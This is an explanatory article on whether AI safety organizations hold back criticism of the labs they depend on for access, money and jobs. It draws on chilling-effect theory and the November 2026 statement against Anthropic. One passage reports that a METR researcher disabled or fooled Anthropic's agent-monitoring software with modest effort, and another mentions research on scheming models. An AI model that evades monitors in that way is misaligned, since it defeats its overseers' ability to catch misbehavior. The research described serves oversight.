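# Self-censorship among AI safety organizations that depend on AI companies

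## AI safety organizations and what they need from AI companies

AI safety organizations study the risks of advanced AI, test AI systems for dangerous behavior, or campaign for rules on how companies build them. Most are small nonprofits. They watch the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A lab controls its models and most of the information about how it makes them, so outsiders usually need its cooperation to judge the danger. Many organizations also want labs to fund them, give them free computing power or listen to their views.

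People in the field disagree about how this need affects public debate. Some think organizations soften or drop their criticism to stay on good terms with the labs, although no lab has told them to. Others think the quiet organizations mostly agree with the labs, or have decided that arguing in private gets better results.

### The organizations

Outside evaluators need the most from AI companies, because they want to test models before release. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It has run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research, which looks for signs that a model is scheming against its developers, announced in January 2026 that it would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose.

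Research groups can do much of their work on models that anyone can buy or download. Redwood Research, for example, develops methods for controlling untrustworthy models, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long argued that nobody knows how to build superhuman AI safely. Policy and campaign groups need the models least. The Center for AI Safety organized a November 2026 statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Guidelight AI Standards sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. Its co-founder Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, is openly hostile to Anthropic in Nolan (2026), *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

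Training programs bring newcomers into the field. MATS pairs them with mentors, some of whom work at labs, and Anthropic runs its own fellowship. The main funder of this work is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

### What a lab can grant or withhold

"Access" here means unreleased models, research accounts and credits, internal information, and meetings, all of which a lab can give or refuse at will. "Goodwill" is the lab's willingness to give access, money, jobs or a hearing to an organization it has no duty to help.

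| What a lab can give | Who depends on it most | What secures it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Outside evaluators | A contract for each project; goodwill for the next one |
| Internal information | Outside evaluators, incident investigators | A contract for each project, with confidentiality terms |
| Free use of models | Evaluators, research groups | Mostly goodwill |
| Money | Evaluators that charge fees, policy groups, academic researchers | A contract once both sides sign; goodwill before that |
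| Jobs | Trainees, and staff at every kind of organization | Goodwill |
| A hearing on company policy | Policy groups, evaluators | Goodwill |

Law plays a small part in giving AI safety organizations access to models. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, since it empowers a regulator, the European AI Office, to evaluate the most capable models and to appoint independent experts to do so. A nonprofit that wants to test an unreleased model on its own initiative has no similar power.

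For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, the models' raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers), and non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI internally. The agreements gave the companies no right to approve the public report, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain evaluation reports for review and approval. But each company decided which of its own non-public information METR could publish, and could leave the exercise without any announcement at any point before it approved that information for the report. The agreements therefore protected METR's conclusions, but the companies' continued participation depended on goodwill. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late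 2026, which would require asking the companies to participate again.

In 2026, a member of Anthropic's staff initiated a collaboration in which a METR researcher spent weeks working inside the company, with access to internal systems, to test the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehavior. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report*, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although Anthropic would have caught the attempt almost immediately had it also monitored the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR's decision to publish this is evidence, though from only one case, against a simple rule that organizations with access stay silent. Apollo Research argues that outside testing is meaningful only when evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, an arrangement that would teach evaluators more but also make them more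 dependent on the company.

Evaluators had much less access a few years ago. In 2024 METR described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots, for which the labs had provided some non-public access and compute credits, and said it did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments from any lab. A commenter on the 2024 post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* proposed as a rule of thumb that once ten people at a lab can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to as well. The commenter also explained that Anthropic had found the work with METR burdensome because it was rebuilding its deployment systems at the time, and keeping a model running for outsiders with proper access control was a nuisance. When a lab turns an evaluator away, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is punishing a critic or is short of engineers.

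Free use of models is easier to overlook than access to unreleased ones, but evaluators use a lot of it. Testing an agent can mean running it for hours, many times over, and labs charge by the token (a fragment of text a few letters long). A critic who lost free use could still pay for released models like any other customer, though a small nonprofit might struggle to afford it. Labs also offer free use well beyond the safety field. Anthropic, for example, has offered Claude to 10,000 scientists at no initial cost.

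With jobs, it is individuals who depend on the labs, so an organization can refuse all lab funding and still employ people who hope to work at a lab next year. The labs also affect what safety organizations have to pay. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, has written that it must hire people who might otherwise go to frontier labs, and so competes with the labs directly for talent. *The Siren Song of the Inside Game* (Douglas, 2026) relays reports that some people apply to safety fellowships mainly because they expect a fast track into a lab. The incentive is clear enough, but these reports are hearsay, with no count of how many applicants think this way.

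Safety organizations also need AI companies to listen to them, and this is the need whose value is hardest to measure. METR prototyped an approach in which developers tie their planned safeguards to the measured capabilities of their models, and many developers have since adopted policies built on the idea. That is a great deal of influence for a small nonprofit, and it depends entirely on companies choosing to listen.

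### Where the money comes from

The two best-known evaluators have opposite policies on taking money from labs. METR states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and that it cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, frontier lab employees. Its donors include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, and it earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies it assesses, so it depends on them in kind, though not for cash.

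Apollo Research argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators deserve fair pay, as in older and larger industries, and says it generally asks clients for the market value of its work. It refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as any other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules guard against a lab paying for a particular finding, but they do less to remove the pressure to keep clients, since a client that disliked a report could decline to hire Apollo again. Apollo says in a recruitment notice that it chooses its own research agenda and what it publishes.

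Most of the field's money has come from philanthropy, much of it from Coefficient Giving, which Douglas calls "by far the largest funder". It supports Redwood Research with a $36 million grant, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it recommended $2,178,700 for Apollo Research, as recorded in *Apollo Research general support*. Coefficient Giving has ties to Anthropic. Douglas notes that its former chief executive and its head of worldview investigations both left to join the company. Its main donors, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic, and their stake was worth billions by the time of the company's stock market listing in November 2026. Moskovitz has still said repeatedly in public that he fears Anthropic, and AI generally, is advancing too quickly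 for society to control, according to a *New York Times* article that Jacobine (2026) excerpts in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. His willingness to speak does not show whether his grantees, who lack his wealth, feel equally free to do so.

Anthropic's listing is about to change the scale of this funding. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), published on October 18, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had contributed 846.8 million shares by the time of the listing, worth about $74 billion at the November 23 price. The Fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, which therefore controls who receives the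 money. Anthropic has mentioned large donations to traditional nonprofits as one possibility, given the labor market as an example of a cause, and ruled out using the Fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. It has promised nothing to AI safety groups by name and has set no timetable.

Anthropic's employees are a separate source of money, and probably a nearer one for safety organizations. About half of the staff are in a program that matches the shares they pledge to charity, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. Canelakes cites a *TechCrunch* estimate that staff had pledged about $23 billion in stock, which would draw roughly $53 billion in matching shares at $95 a share. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their holdings until spring 2027. The seven founders have also pledged 80% of their personal equity, about $112 billion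 at the offer price, but Anthropic describes those pledges in its prospectus as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. According to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026), Anthropic estimates that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the "public good" in some form.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, held about 26% of the company after a restructuring in October 2025. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health and to what it calls AI resilience. OpenAI staff have also had chances to donate equity.

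Donations from a lab's employees are separate from donations by the lab itself. An engineer at Anthropic may well give to a group that attacks Anthropic, though nobody yet knows how often that will happen. Douglas expects the new money to strengthen the "inside game", meaning attempts to influence labs through trust, cooperation and private argument, at the expense of the "outside game" of public criticism, law and political pressure. This is a guess, since most of these donors have not yet donated, but an organization planning its 2027 budget still has to guess what kind of writing will appeal to them.

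AI companies pay directly for some outside work. Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that advocates for AI safeguards. It has also opened a $5 million program for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing.

### Silence that nobody ordered

Self-censorship means deliberately withholding something that one believes and is free to say. An evaluator that doesn't criticize a lab's safety plan because it sees nothing wrong with it is not self-censoring, and neither is one that stays silent because it signed a confidentiality agreement. Self-censorship can result from a chilling effect, in which fear, uncertainty or social pressure discourages legitimate speech without any direct prohibition. Anticipatory compliance means doing what one expects a powerful party to want before that party asks. It is broader than self-censorship because it includes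 actions as well as speech, such as choosing a research topic that will not embarrass a lab.

Much of what safety organizations don't say about AI companies falls outside these definitions because the organizations agreed to keep it confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. Readers therefore can't tell from METR's silence about a model whether it is self-censoring.

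OpenAI's former exit terms are the clearest contrast with unprompted silence, because they required silence in writing. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign a general release with a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticize OpenAI. The terms forbade them even to mention the clause, and anyone who refused to sign or later broke the promise risked losing equity they had already earned. After *Vox* reported on this, OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from it.

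Even in this case, the line between a contractual restriction and a chilling effect is unclear. Barnes signed the release when she left OpenAI. She later wrote that, on more recent legal advice, the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and that as far as she remembered, she had assumed OpenAI could not mean to sue people for saying true and reasonable things. (She also sold her OpenAI equity to limit any conflict of interest with METR's work.) Another signer might have taken the same words literally and said nothing for years. A contract that no court would enforce can still have a chilling effect on people who fear it.

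The companies' redactions in METR's 2026 pilot were silence under contract. But METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected how it designed the exercise, including the offer of a silent exit, and how hard it pushed back on redactions. That comes close to anticipatory compliance, although some of it may have been ordinary bargaining, since a company that disliked the terms could have declined to take part. METR adds that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its core assessment. Those omissions could reflect careful editing, or METR could have used that reason to justify being polite to the companies.

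The dispute depends on two questions. The first is how to tell self-censorship from agreement or ordinary editorial care. The second is how likely a lab is to retaliate against an organization that criticizes it, by withdrawing access or money or by refusing to listen to it. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because people can censor themselves for fear of a penalty that no lab would impose, and some may keep criticizing a lab that does punish its critics.

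## Why people stay quiet when nobody has asked them to

Legal scholars and social scientists have long tried to explain why people hold back when nobody has told them to, but they have mostly studied people who fear governments rather than companies. Some think people keep quiet because they fear what might happen if they speak, while others think people who are unsure how to behave copy what those around them seem to be doing. Either could be true of a safety organization that never criticizes a lab. The difference matters because a lab's promise not to punish critics might end silence caused by fear but would do much less about silence caused by custom.

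### Silence as a response to risk

The term "chilling effect" comes from American free speech law. The Supreme Court relied on the idea during the Cold War to strike down anti-communist statutes that reached too far, and legal scholar Frederick Schauer's *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978) gave the first comprehensive theory of it. Schauer treated chilling as deterrence. People may worry about saying something even when they are confident it is lawful, because laws are vague, courts make mistakes and a legal defense costs money even when it succeeds. A rational speaker allows for the chance of a wrongful penalty and says less than the law permits. The penalties Schauer lists range from fines and prison to the loss of a government benefit. The last is closest to what a safety organization risks, since a lab can't fine it but can withdraw its support.

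The Supreme Court described this kind of caution in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a case about an Alabama libel law. Justice William Brennan wrote, in a passage quoted in Jonathon Penney's *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), that critics of officials might withhold a true statement out of "doubt whether it can be proved in court" or fear of the expense. An outside evaluator can be in a similar position even when no court is involved. It might suspect that a lab monitors its models badly but have only partial evidence, some of it confidential, and expect the lab to dispute the claim in public.

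Schauer called chilling effect theory a branch of decision theory, and a simple calculation shows that silence can be rational even when retaliation is unlikely. Suppose, using invented figures, that access to a lab's models is worth 100 units to an evaluator, and that publishing a criticism would bring it 4 units, perhaps in reputation or approval from donors. If *p* is the chance that the lab responds by ending its access, the evaluator can expect to gain 4 − 100*p* by publishing, which is zero when *p* is 4%. At 5% it expects to lose 1 unit, so it does better to stay quiet, even though the lab would do nothing nineteen times out of twenty.

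Now suppose that society as a whole, including the evaluator, would gain 30 units from the criticism. The evaluator receives only 4 of those units, so the other 26 don't affect its decision. If they did, publishing would be worthwhile up to a 30% chance of losing access. When the chance is between 4% and 30%, the evaluator does best by keeping quiet, but society is worse off. In a related argument about the law, Alex and Erwin Chemerinsky hold in *Chill* (2026) that because speech benefits people other than the speaker, courts should do more about a law that chills speech than protect the individuals who sue.

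This calculation assumes that only the evaluator suffers when it loses access. If it uses that access to catch dangerous models before release, the public suffers too. If the total loss is 300 units rather than 100, publishing is worthwhile for society only when the risk of losing access is below 10%. An organization that keeps quiet for this reason may be right, though it also has an obvious motive to overestimate how much the public benefits from its access.

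The evaluator could also tone the criticism down. Say a milder version would bring 3 units and carry a 1% risk, while the blunt version would bring 4 units and carry a 5% risk. The milder version has an expected value of 2, compared with −1 for the blunt version and zero for silence, so the evaluator publishes the milder one. So deterrence can explain mild criticism as well as silence.

The break-even point depends on what the lab can take away. If an organization would lose only free credits worth 20 units, it could tolerate a risk of up to 20% for the same 4-unit benefit. A campaign group that gets nothing from the lab has no access to lose by speaking. Nobody knows *p* precisely, and a cautious director who guesses that it is between 1% and 10% may well plan for 10%.

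### Influence without orders

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this kind of influence in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. People change their behavior to suit the response they expect from someone more powerful. That person can then get their way without giving an order, or even knowing that anything has changed. The silent exit that METR offered companies in its 2026 exercise may be a mild example.

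If Friedrich is right, the fact that a lab has never cut off a critic is weak evidence that it tolerates criticism, because the organizations that would have angered it may have kept quiet. Organizations can also misjudge how a lab would react. An evaluator might soften a report to avoid angering a lab whose staff would have welcomed the blunt version, which would give the lab more influence than it wanted.

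The US Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013). Lawyers, journalists and others said that fear of government interception had kept them from having confidential conversations. The Court refused to hear their claim because they could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was likely to. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky object that this missed the point of the complaint, which was that the threat had already stopped lawful conversations. They add that the plaintiffs could never have met the Court's requirement, because the National Security Agency does not tell people when it intercepts their communications. A safety organization may find it equally hard to prove that a lab passed it over because of something the organization published.

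But the court had reason to be wary. Anyone can claim to feel chilled, and someone determined to find hidden influence can use Friedrich's rule to read it into any silence. Applying the rule to a particular organization requires some sign that it anticipated a reaction, such as a draft that became milder after someone asked how the lab would take it.

### Silence as conformity

Penney, a legal scholar and social scientist at Osgoode Hall Law School, thinks the deterrence theory misses most of what happens. In Penney's view, chilling effects arise because people who are unsure how to act do what they believe others would do in their place, and fear of a specific penalty is secondary. People following the norm may say nothing, or they may say something more agreeable than they otherwise would have, so chilling produces speech as well as suppressing it.

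Much of the support for this comes from social psychology. In the 1930s Muzafer Sherif put people in a dark room and asked how far a point of light had moved. The light was stationary but appeared to move in the dark, and people on their own gave widely different answers. When they answered aloud in groups of three, their estimates converged. They kept to the group's answer even when they later did the task alone, which suggests that they had come to believe it. Yuval Feldman and Alon Harel later found in experiments that people facing an ambiguous law rely mainly on social norms to decide what to do, and do so more heavily as the ambiguity grows.

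Evaluators reporting on a lab's safety plan are in a very different position from people in a dark-room experiment. They have expertise and evidence, and they can take months to reach a view. But there is no correct answer they could measure for how harshly to word the report, and they may well look to their peers on that question.

According to a *Book review* by Te-Ying Chen (2026), Penney's 2025 book identifies four elements that cause chilling effects: observation, uncertainty, personalization, and power or authority. All four are present to some degree in dealings between labs and safety organizations.

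People who know they are being watched tend to stay closer to what others approve of. In a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, which Penney cites, some participants saw terms of agreement reminding them that their online activity could be monitored. The reminder made those who thought their political opinions were outside the mainstream less willing to express them. AI safety is a small field in which lab employees mentor trainees and can easily read what organizations publish, so critics can expect the people they criticize to notice.

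Organizations whose access depends on a lab's goodwill can't be sure how much criticism is too much. No written rule sets a limit, and when a lab refuses access, the reason may have nothing to do with criticism.

Personalization means that the threat or attention is aimed at a particular person. Penney tested its effect in a 2017 survey that asked people how they would respond to several imagined situations. A new law against certain online speech chilled them least, monitoring by the government or an internet company chilled them more, and a legal threat addressed to them personally chilled them most. Penney presents the results as a "chilling effects curve", but a curve of the type he used can pass through any three averages, and he tested only three levels of personalization, so the evidence supports only a ranking. That ranking also fits Schauer's theory, since a person who receives a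 legal threat has good reason to think a penalty has become more likely.

Personal relationships matter a lot for an evaluator. Its staff may know and like the few people at the lab who will read the report and help decide on the next project. An author can soften a sentence to spare an acquaintance's feelings without thinking about access.

A powerful organization's norms have more force when people also respect its expertise. Labs control access to their systems and employ many of the leading experts on them. An outsider might defer to a lab for fear of losing access, or because they assume the lab knows better. The deference looks the same either way, and the outsider may not be sure of the reason.

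Penney uses the idea that chilling produces speech to answer skeptics. The legal scholar Eric Posner argued in 2013 that the supposed chill was theoretical, because Americans had not become less politically active during twelve years of expanding surveillance. Penney replies that people can keep talking while their speech becomes less adventurous. By the same reasoning, a long list of publications doesn't show that a safety organization speaks freely.

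This reply makes the theory hard to test. Penney's definition of conformity includes silence, agreeable speech, and even online abuse where abuse is the local norm. If nearly any behavior can be a chilling effect, researchers can identify one only by knowing what people would have said otherwise, which is usually unknown.

### The Wikipedia study

Penney's best-known evidence is about what people read. In June 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed large-scale online surveillance by the NSA. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) asked whether people then became warier of looking up terrorism on Wikipedia. He chose 48 articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and Al Qaeda, from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Respondents to a separate survey rated these topics as sensitive for privacy. He compared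 the articles' monthly page views before and after the disclosures, from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles drew nearly 81 million views in that time.

Average monthly views were 526,614 (19.5%) lower after June 2013 than before. Comparing averages can mislead if traffic was already rising or falling, so Penney also fitted separate trends to the months before and after the disclosures, leaving out the article on Hamas as an outlier. He found an immediate drop of 693,617 views, or 25%. Views had been growing by about 41,000 a month before June 2013 and declined afterward, which suggests the effect was more than a brief scare. (Penney's text puts the later decline at 67,513 views a month, but his table lists the same number as the change in the trend, which would make the decline only about 26,000.) *Chilling Effects* (2016), an announcement by Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney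 was a fellow, described the fall as nearly 30 percent.

Penney checked whether traffic had fallen across Wikipedia by running the same analysis on 25 articles about security, 34 about infrastructure and 26 of the site's most popular articles. None of the three groups showed a statistically significant drop in June 2013. But the statistical model fitted the security and popular articles poorly, so their results are weak evidence either way, and the infrastructure articles are the main comparison.

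The study has other limits. Page views don't show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and Penney notes that the effects interact with events such as war and conflict. The Boston Marathon bombing, for instance, happened two months before the disclosures and could have raised traffic for a while, making the following months look low. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 41 countries and also found a drop, of roughly 4%, in searches for terms that might get a person into trouble with the government. It seems likely, then, that the disclosures discouraged some people from looking up sensitive topics, though the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

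We also can't use the Wikipedia results to estimate how often safety organizations hold back, because those results are about reading, not criticizing. A person who skips an article about dirty bombs gives up very little, so even a faint worry might be enough to deter them, whereas an organization that drops a finding from a report gives up part of its purpose.

### Does deterrence survive?

Penney makes several objections to the deterrence theory. Experiments in psychology show that people often don't weigh costs against benefits, or do it badly under pressure. Many don't know the laws that are supposed to deter them. Researchers who pooled studies of crime found that deterrence had "modest to negligible" effects. People can also be chilled without any legal threat. Reading Wikipedia is legal, and Penney found no news reports of arrests for it during the study period, so the fear of legal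 punishment that Schauer describes can't explain why traffic fell.

Most of this evidence is about how the general public responds to the law. Directors of small evaluators are in a different situation because they know which companies they depend on, negotiate terms with them, and discuss the relationship with their boards. They don't need to calculate *p* precisely, because a rough sense that a report would annoy someone important can have the same effect.

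Penney also accepts that a penalty deters better when it is targeted, severe, and likely to follow quickly. Losing access would be targeted and, for some evaluators, severe, but it is less clear that it would be likely or quick. A lab could leave a critic out of its next round of testing months later and give no reason, which would make the penalty hard to prove but also a weaker deterrent.

The Wikipedia study counts against a theory of deterrence limited to legal penalties, but not against the general idea that people keep quiet to avoid harm. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove had already extended Schauer's theory to cover harms other than legal punishment, such as ending up on a watch list or having embarrassing information come out. Penney concedes that Solove's version easily explains the fall in traffic. Safety organizations mainly worry about losing access rather than going to court,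 so the general idea is the one that matters for them.

Penney also argues against Solove by citing experiments in which people behaved better when shown a picture of watching eyes, although they knew nobody was there. No harm could follow, so fear of harm can't be the cause. This research is shaky, however. Two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, found that such pictures do not make people more generous, while other work still finds that they reduce antisocial behavior. Penney reports both sides, but the research is a weak basis for conclusions about professional organizations.

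Conformity probably explains some silence that deterrence can't, particularly among people with nothing at stake. Deterrence may still matter where the stakes are high. Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky, writing four years after Penney's article, still define chilled speech in terms of deterrence, though they don't try to answer his objections.

### How a norm survives without support

A group can keep following a norm that most of its members privately reject, usually because each of them wrongly believes that few others reject it. Psychologists call this shared mistake pluralistic ignorance.

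Eight of twelve safety organizations could privately think a lab's safety plan is inadequate without any of them saying so. Each of the eight directors would see that the other eleven organizations had raised no objection, conclude that they found the plan acceptable, and say nothing. The other organizations could then take that director's silence as a sign of approval too.

These directors may stay quiet even if they don't fear the lab, because they dislike being the odd one out or doubt their own judgment when so many competent people seem to disagree. That doubt would be reasonable if eleven organizations had each studied the plan and approved it. But the directors are mistaking silence for approval, and some of the eleven are silent only because they made the same mistake.

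The mistaken belief can also be about manners. All twelve directors might know that the plan is unpopular and still suppose that their colleagues would think it rude or naive to attack a lab in public. If most of them would be glad to see someone do it, they are all obeying a norm that few of them support.

Penney cites research showing that norms can last for generations even when people don't think they are right. He argues that chilling helps entrench them, because the opinions people hear in public are the conforming ones, which the majority may not share. Both points are about norms in general and do not establish that AI safety has a norm of this kind. Establishing that would require knowing what people in the field believe in private.

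Pluralistic ignorance can also end quickly. If an anonymous poll showed the twelve directors that eight of them agreed, they would no longer have that reason to stay silent. The poll would not remove the fear of losing access, because a lab can punish a popular criticism as easily as an unpopular one. It might still encourage frightened directors to speak together, since a lab would find it awkward to cut off eight organizations at once.

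### What each explanation predicts

Deterrence and conformity lead to different predictions about what would change an organization's behavior.

| What changes | If fear of a penalty causes the silence | If conformity causes the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence shows that critics rarely lose access | Criticism increases | Little changes until the norm does |
| A respected organization criticizes a lab | Others wait to see how the lab reacts | Others follow, however the lab reacts |
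| An organization stops needing access | It becomes more critical | It stays about as polite as its peers |
| An organization's peers become more combative | It stays quiet while it still needs the lab | It becomes more combative too |

Under deterrence, an evaluator will speak only if the risk is small compared with the stakes. In the example with 100 units of access, evidence that lowered the evaluator's estimate of the risk from 30% to 10% would change nothing, because staying quiet is the better choice at any risk above 4%. Convincing evidence would also be hard to collect in such a small field. If each critic had a 5% chance of being punished, there would still be about a 36% chance that twenty critics in a row escaped punishment. An evaluator who saw all twenty keep their access could therefore still reasonably stay quiet.

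If people stay quiet out of conformity, reassurance from a lab would do little by itself, because they are watching each other more than the lab. Conformity also predicts silence among organizations that have nothing to lose, which is hard to explain by deterrence. The same pressure applies to the labs' opponents. In a circle where everyone is hostile to AI companies, someone who privately thinks a lab has behaved well may keep quiet about it, or criticize the lab more harshly than they think it deserves.

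The two causes will often be mixed. A norm of politeness may have begun when labs seemed likely to punish critics, then continued as ordinary good manners after people forgot the reason. If a lab promised not to retaliate and people still stayed quiet, that could mean that conformity was the cause, or that nobody believed the promise.

Deterrence probably better explains any silence among outside evaluators, who have the most to lose and deal with the labs directly. Conformity is more plausible for research groups that work on publicly available models, though their staff also have something to lose if they hope to work at a lab.

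## The case that safety organizations are holding back criticism

The most direct claim that safety organizations are censoring themselves came from Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, after the center led a public statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Hendrycks said that many safety groups privately agreed with the statement but felt unable to sign it "without risking relationships or future funding". Two other people in the field, Raymond Douglas and Akash Wasil, have argued more broadly that money, jobs and friendships discourage criticism of the labs. Such pressures could work without any lab asking for silence.

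### The MisAnthropic Statement

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, which is three sentences long, appeared on November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to build AI that can improve itself, although the company has warned that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They say Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules that suit it while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic is not a safe AI company and urge people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

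The center made more specific charges in its announcement, as Constantin reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It said that Anthropic warned about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. It also said that in February the company had removed its unilateral pause commitments from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will slow development or strengthen safeguards, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

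The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), describes the center as having joined a coalition by signing a statement. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86*, an issue of the center's newsletter, that the center had led the effort, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories. The second description seems more accurate, since the statement's website lists the center's email addresses for press and general inquiries.

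That website lists about ninety signatories. Roughly half are academics, many of them in mathematics, law or philosophy. The academics include the economist Oliver Hart and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Some signatories want AI to advance faster, including Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc. Others, such as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, have built AI companies. Hendrycks said that people in the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

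The safety organizations on the list are mostly ones that campaign, such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI and The Midas Project. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), signed as well. None of the displayed signatories gives METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or MATS as an affiliation. (Rumman Chowdhury, whose company Humane Intelligence tests AI systems, is a partial exception to the absence of evaluators.)

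This is roughly the pattern we would expect if dependence on the labs discouraged criticism. A mathematics professor with a permanent post risks little by signing, and a group that campaigns for a pause has no access to lose, while an evaluator may need Anthropic's cooperation next month. But the list is weak evidence on its own. The website omits more than 900 names, so some staff of the missing organizations may have signed. Evaluators also have a reason to avoid joint attacks on a company they assess, whatever they think of it.

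### What Hendrycks reported

Hendrycks's report is stronger evidence than the list because it covers what the organizations believed as well as what they did. If it is accurate, these groups agreed with the statement but withheld their names out of fear, which fits the definition of self-censorship. But he named no group, and the fear he reported was the groups' own expectation of what would happen if they signed. He described no threat from Anthropic and no case in which anyone had withdrawn funding.

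That expectation may not have been about Anthropic as a company. "Relationships" could mean an evaluator's working contacts at the lab or friendships with its staff. "Future funding" could come from Anthropic, its employees or another donor who dislikes public attacks. Employees are a plausible guess because a group that signed in November 2026 risked annoying them a few months before many of them could donate.

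A threat to future funding is also hard to detect. When a donor cancels a grant, the recipient can ask why, but a grant the donor never makes leaves no record. Even the donor may not realize that a signature on a list influenced the decision.

Hendrycks may have come close to running the kind of private poll that can end pluralistic ignorance when he asked groups to sign the statement. A director who turned him down might have thought that other organizations approved of Anthropic, but Hendrycks knew that several had agreed with the statement and refused to sign for the same reason as that director. His report shared some of that knowledge. It would probably have helped more if he had been able to name the organizations, because a director deciding whether to speak wants to know which others would do the same.

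Hendrycks's claim is hard to corroborate. A group that confirmed it would have to reveal the opinion it had been keeping private, and because he accused no specific organization, none had much reason to deny it. The closest support comes from Steven Adler of Guidelight AI Standards, who told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed. But Adler was talking about researchers, and he did not say that they were hiding this opinion or why they might. The same article also describes plenty of open criticism of Anthropic. Prominent people in AI safety broke with the company publicly before its listing, and more than 100 protesters stood outside its headquarters on the day it listed.

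Anthropic has defended its conduct but has not addressed whether safety groups are afraid of it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision. Two months earlier, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives, a spokesperson said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company cited its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the Center for AI Safety says Anthropic weakened in February.

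Anthropic had already answered a related complaint about its lobbying in October, when the press obtained a draft AI safety bill that the company had given to congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said policymakers had asked what Anthropic's published proposals would look like as legislation, and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that circulating a bill shows lawmakers what a company is asking for.

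These answers do not refute Hendrycks's claim. Anthropic could be right about its safeguards and its lobbying, and safety groups could still be afraid to criticize it. It is also unclear what the company could say to settle the matter, since a promise not to resent a signature would do little to reassure a director who expected quiet disfavor from individual employees.

### A pull toward the labs

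Douglas, an AI safety researcher, published his essay two days before the statement came out, so he was not repeating Hendrycks, though the two may have heard from some of the same people. He argues that the field has "a structural pull to overinvest in cosying up with frontier labs" at the expense of holding them publicly to account. In his view, a movement does best when some people build trust with companies and others put pressure on them, but nobody in AI safety decides how many people do each. People take whichever role is rewarded around them, and Douglas thinks this leaves too many of them close to the labs. He says one result is that junior researchers err on the side of caution when criticizing labs.

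Wasil, who has written on AI policy, made a similar case in 2024, around the time of several well-known resignations from OpenAI. He called criticism of labs an "under-incentivized public good", as in the earlier example of the evaluator who receives little of the benefit from publishing. He also thought people underestimated the "soft power" of labs, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most labs are based. His account is now two years old and describes a smaller and poorer field.

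Both writers list pressures that don't depend on a lab making demands. Their claims are a mix of public record, personal impression, and hearsay.

### Money

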